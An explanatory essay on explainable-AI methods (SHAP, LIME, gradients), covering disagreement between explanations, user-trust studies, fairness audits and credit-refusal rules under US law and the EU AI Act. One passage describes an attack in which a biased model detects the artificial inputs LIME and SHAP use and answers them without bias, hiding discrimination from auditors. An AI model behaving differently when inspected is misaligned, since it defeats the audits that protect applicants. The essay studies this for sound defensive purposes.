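People can also trust any of the four without good reason. Trust is warranted if there is evidence that the thing does what people rely on it for. The trust people feel shows in what they say and do. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, show how much the two can differ. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to an accuracy of 96%, then trained the same classifier on random labels, which could teach it nothing about cancer. In the cases they show, the SHAP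 explanations of the two are hard to tell apart, so a doctor might find either chart convincing, even the one that explains the worthless model.

Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME as a way to establish users' trust. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that this aim is ambiguous. Patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while in other settings people trust a decision only once they understand the reasons. An incorrect explanation can still reassure people who trust without understanding.

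### Method disagreement

When the gradient and SHAP disagree about a model, the model's predictions and accuracy do not change. The disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt one's reading of the explanation, but not in itself a reason to doubt the prediction. A data scientist who trusts a loan denial only if an explanation shows that a past bankruptcy counted towards it may be judging the prediction by a difference in baselines.

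The officer should first write down the question, such as whether slightly more income would help, and set aside explanations that answer a different one. Running the model on changed inputs can often settle disagreements among those that remain.

Disagreement between methods can also be weak, indirect evidence about the model. Methods tend to disagree more where a model's output curves sharply, so strong disagreement may mean that a small error in the applicant's records could change the decision. The lender can easily check this by altering the records a little and running the model again.

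Krishna and colleagues also asked the 25 participants in their survey about the COMPAS network, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, which explanation they would rely on and why. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations and was told to assume that the prediction was correct. In 68% of responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient times Input 7.0%, which must be shares of the disagreements that involved each method, since each appeared in only a third of the possible pairs.

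Participants' most common reason for choosing one method over another, at 33%, was that it was better in general because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication. This can be a good reason. For example, a participant who objected that the gradient holds only "very locally" was describing which question the gradient can be used to answer. But a recent publication date is little evidence that a method is better. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. This preference is mostly habit, because gradients work for any neural network, including one that takes tabular data.

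The other common reason, at 32%, was that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. This is the most worrying of the three if the explanation is meant to check the model. Someone who always keeps the explanation that looks sensible will conclude that the model is sensible, whatever it does. One participant, however, treated an odd explanation as a warning. Gradient times Input gave weight only to age and race, and the participant suggested that the data might be biased.

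Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules to choose a method, five described no way of choosing, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure of 86% appears to combine the first two groups, so it would describe 12 people. The survey is useful as a list of the reasons people give, but it can't show how common each one is among data scientists.

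### Model disagreement

When one method explains two equally accurate models differently, each explanation may be right about its own model. But the disagreement undermines any conclusion about the world that rests on one of them. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions. They show a patient for whom the predictions agree but the SHAP explanations differ, so neither explanation alone shows what matters in diabetes.

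The conflict also means the lender needs a reason for choosing this model. In the Adult data, for example, the choice between XGBoost and logistic regression determined whether sex appeared among the top three features.

When explanations of different models disagree, this is a reason to doubt a prediction only if the models' predictions also differ. If two models of similar accuracy give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about an applicant, one of them is wrong, and the case is worth reviewing.

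Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether showing people such a conflict makes them less likely to accept wrong predictions. Their 178 online participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or invented by paid writers. A linear classifier supplied a prediction for each review and was wrong on 8 of them. The researchers chose only reviews on which a neural network made the opposite prediction, and they divided the participants into four groups:

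| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | the classifier's prediction |
| One explanation | the prediction and the words that supported it, according to LIME |
| Dissenting explanation | the same, plus the neural network's opposite prediction and its supporting words |
| Both sides from one model | the prediction, with the classifier's words for and against it |

The study measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. Overreliance was significantly lower with a dissenting explanation than with a single explanation (p < 0.001) or with one model explaining both sides (p = 0.009). Evidence against the prediction therefore reduced overreliance more when it came from a second model. Participants who saw dissenting explanations also reported the least trust in the AI. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.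 A single explanation did not increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone, although the researchers had expected it to.

It is less clear that the participants learned when to trust the classifier. If they had rejected two more of the eight wrong predictions and none of the right ones, their accuracy would have risen by 10 percentage points. Reingold and colleagues also had 45 people judge the reviews without any AI. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, these people's agreement with the classifier was 0.12, compared with 0.34 for participants shown one explanation. With a dissenting explanation, agreement fell close to the level of people working alone, so the participants seem to have gone back to their own judgement.

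That did not lower their accuracy here, because people alone were right about 61% of the time and the classifier was right on 60% of these reviews. On the full dataset the classifier is right 87% of the time and people at most 62%, so people who habitually ignored it would make more errors. No group saw the second model's opposite prediction without its explanation, so the prediction alone may have produced the effect.

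### Ground-truth and stakeholder disagreement

If an explanation contradicts what can be read directly from an interpretable model, that is a reason to distrust the explanation method, provided that both are answers to the same question. If a program returns the wrong SHAP values for a linear model such as the earlier 3x₁ + x₂, the lender should distrust its output for every model, including neural networks whose SHAP values nobody can work out by hand.

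Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A linear model has no curves or interactions for the program to get wrong, so a program that gives correct values for a linear model may still give incorrect values for a large network.

Stakeholders such as a loan officer and a risk manager can disagree without any model, so their disagreement is not evidence against one. It does mean that a faithful explanation will surprise at least one of them. Both may be right if the officer is thinking of what an applicant could change and the manager of what predicts losses. Nyrup and Robinson point out that one can explain a cheetah's speed by its muscles, the fast prey it hunts or the evolutionary history of its species, and that each explanation can be the best one for some purpose.

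If they do mean the same thing, the lender's records can help settle the disagreement. Suppose the officer thinks tenure matters and the model gives it almost no weight. The lender can check whether, among past borrowers with similar debt and income, those with longer tenure repaid more often. If they did, the model may have missed something, and if not, the officer's expectation is probably out of date. The same check applies to the other kind of ground-truth disagreement, in which a person's expectation conflicts with the weights of an interpretable model.

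| Conflict | What it bears on first | What it leaves standing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods, one model | the reading of the explanation | the prediction and the model's accuracy | state the question, then run the model on changed inputs |
| Two models, one method | claims about the world and the choice of model | each explanation, as an account of its own model | compare rankings across good models, and their predictions for this case |
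| Method and a model's known workings | the method or the software | the model | work out the right answer to the same question |
| Person and a model's known workings, or two people | the fit between expectations and the model | a faithful explanation | ask for the reason behind the expectation and test it on outcomes |

### Explanations as idealised models

LIME's linear model isn't the network it explains, which could be a reason never to put much trust in a post hoc explanation. Sullivan cites Rudin's view that such explanations "must be wrong". The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving the interactions out makes it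 easier to see which factors do affect that relationship.

Sullivan reports that Fleisher treats LIME as an idealisation of the same kind. Its linear model misrepresents how the network computes a decision in order to pick out the features that made the main difference. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (Central New York Humanities Corridor), Fleisher argues that this view can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem.

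Idealisation can explain conflicts between methods that simplify a model for different purposes. For example, the gradient and Integrated Gradients approximate the lender's curved score with different straight lines, and each is informative about a different comparison. But two explanations that answer the same question can also conflict because one is less accurate, and calling that one idealised doesn't defend it. Similarly, at high pressure the ideal gas law predicts a gas's pressure less accurately than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for interactions between molecules.

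Sullivan objects mainly that Fleisher shows what LIME and SHAP aim to do without showing that they succeed. An idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the decision. One way to test this is to remove every feature the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did exactly this, though Han and colleagues came close when they altered the features each method ranked lowest.

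The lender's example shows that even this test needs a baseline. The score was min(x₁, 1) + 0.5 × x₂, and the lender approved applicants who scored 1.4 or more. For the applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1, the gradient for income is zero, which implies that income is irrelevant. Resetting income to 1.5 leaves the score at 1.5 and the loan approved, so the gradient passes the test. Resetting income to 0 lowers the score to 0.5 and the loan is denied, so the gradient fails. Whether it is harmless to ignore income therefore depends on which changes in income the applicant cares about.

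A simplification can also be harmless for one purpose and misleading for another. Sullivan gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which the health institute RIVM saved computing time by assuming that deposits from roads spread only 5 km. Deposits from farms could travel much further in the model, so farms got too much of the blame. RIVM later removed the assumption. Attribution methods divide credit and blame among features, so they can make the same kind of error.

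The audience also matters. People who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it fails. A loan applicant who receives a bar chart has no comparable knowledge and may take the chart for a full account of the decision. Sullivan therefore wants suppliers to tell users what an explanation is for and where it stops being reliable, and researchers to test whether users have understood this.

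### Suppliers with an interest in the answer

What disagreement implies for trust depends largely on whether the supplier of an explanation wants the same thing as the person who receives it. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Having several explanations can be useful to the developers, but the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can contest.

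A human expert's explanation can give us good reason to trust the expert if we can test what they tell us and if we deal with them repeatedly, so that they lose our trust when they mislead us. An applicant refused by a bank usually can't test the bank's explanation and may never deal with the bank again. The applicant may trust the bank more after reading the explanation, but has little evidence for that trust.

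The supplier can often choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data, using one common type of model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to get a convenient explanation without changing the model or the data: switch to another method, change the settings, or rerun a method that uses random samples until a suitable result appears. In its example of a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. A bank that wanted to hide discrimination could show either of the first two explanations, and both would be technically correct.

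Hiding discrimination is only one possible motive for choosing a particular explanation. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could choose an explanation that blames the driver for an accident, or that a recruitment site could advise a rejected candidate to learn the programming language Python and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the advice. A lender could also give applicants it likes easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tell the others to double their income. The model could treat both groups equally, so an audit of its decisions alone would miss the difference in advice. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper gives no evidence that any lender or manufacturer has done these things.

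Agreement between methods is no protection if the supplier also controls the model. Goethals and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Slack and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP both make a biased model look harmless. The attack works because both methods run the model on artificial inputs. A second classifier detects these inputs, and the system returns unbiased predictions for them while real applicants still get biased ones.

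Bordt and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial contexts. They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision and that the supplier will exploit the ambiguity. But exact Shapley values are fully determined once someone has fixed the question, including the baseline. If a regulator or a contract settles the method, settings and random seed before the applicant applies, the supplier can no longer pick an explanation to suit the case. Goethals and colleagues similarly want suppliers to disclose their method and settings for now, and governments to agree on standards later, with independent auditors and a say for the people affected.

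Requiring a particular explanation method still lets the supplier choose the model, and only an outsider with access to the model can confirm that the supplier followed the rules. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that much access would usually do better to test the decisions directly. They are right about finding discrimination, but a refused loan applicant also needs to know what to dispute or change, which the applicant can't learn from statistics about other people's loans.

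### Fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem to audits that use SHAP to look for proxies, features that stand in for a protected attribute. Suppose postcode is a proxy for race, and postcode and income are highly correlated and about equally important. Each then has a roughly even chance of ranking higher in a newly trained model. Caraker and colleagues conclude that two auditors could reach opposite verdicts, and that the verdict depends on the random seed rather than on how much the model relies on the proxy.

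The first conclusion holds if the auditors examine two different models. The second is mistaken, because models with different rankings can really differ in how much they rely on postcode, just as the earlier models differed in how they used two copies of income. An audit of the deployed model gives a stable result if it uses fixed settings and enough samples, but that result doesn't carry over to the next model, so the lender has to repeat the audit after retraining.

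Even a stable ranking is a poor test of discrimination, as the earlier example with household status showed. Auditors should compare approval and error rates between groups and check whether changing only the recorded sex changes a decision, neither of which requires an attribution.

### Refusal notices in the United States

A refusal notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has to describe the factors that the lender's own model scored, so it doesn't matter legally that another good model would have produced other reasons. How the lender selects the reasons matters more, and the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, limits the choice. For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who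 only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

These are in effect two baselines. In the earlier loan example, SHAP with the average applicant as its baseline ranked debt first, income second and tenure third under model 1. The notice should list debt first and tenure second, because income raised the score and so can't be a reason for the refusal. A lender that took its reasons from the plain gradient would have put income first and misled the applicant.

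Retraining can still change the reasons that similar applicants receive. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the main reason for refusal changed between models in 20% of cases when two features had a correlation of 0.3, in none at 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28% at 0.9. Correlation alone therefore predicts poorly how stable a lender's notices will be, so the lender has to retrain its own model a few times to find out.

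### The EU AI Act

Bordt and colleagues concluded that a draft of the European Union's AI Act probably created no general duty to explain. The draft required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The final Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects the person and relies on a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that scores creditworthiness, though some listed systems are exempt.

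The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 13 will then require providers to tell their customers about known or foreseeable circumstances in which using a system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Caraker and colleagues argue that this includes the instability of SHAP audits when features are correlated. Their reading of the law is more convincing for a lender that relies on SHAP to detect discrimination than for one that tests its decisions directly, because an unstable ranking could cause only the first lender to miss discrimination.

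Article 86 does not specify an explanation method or a baseline. Unless regulators or courts do so, a European lender will have more freedom than an American one to choose which reasons a refused applicant sees.
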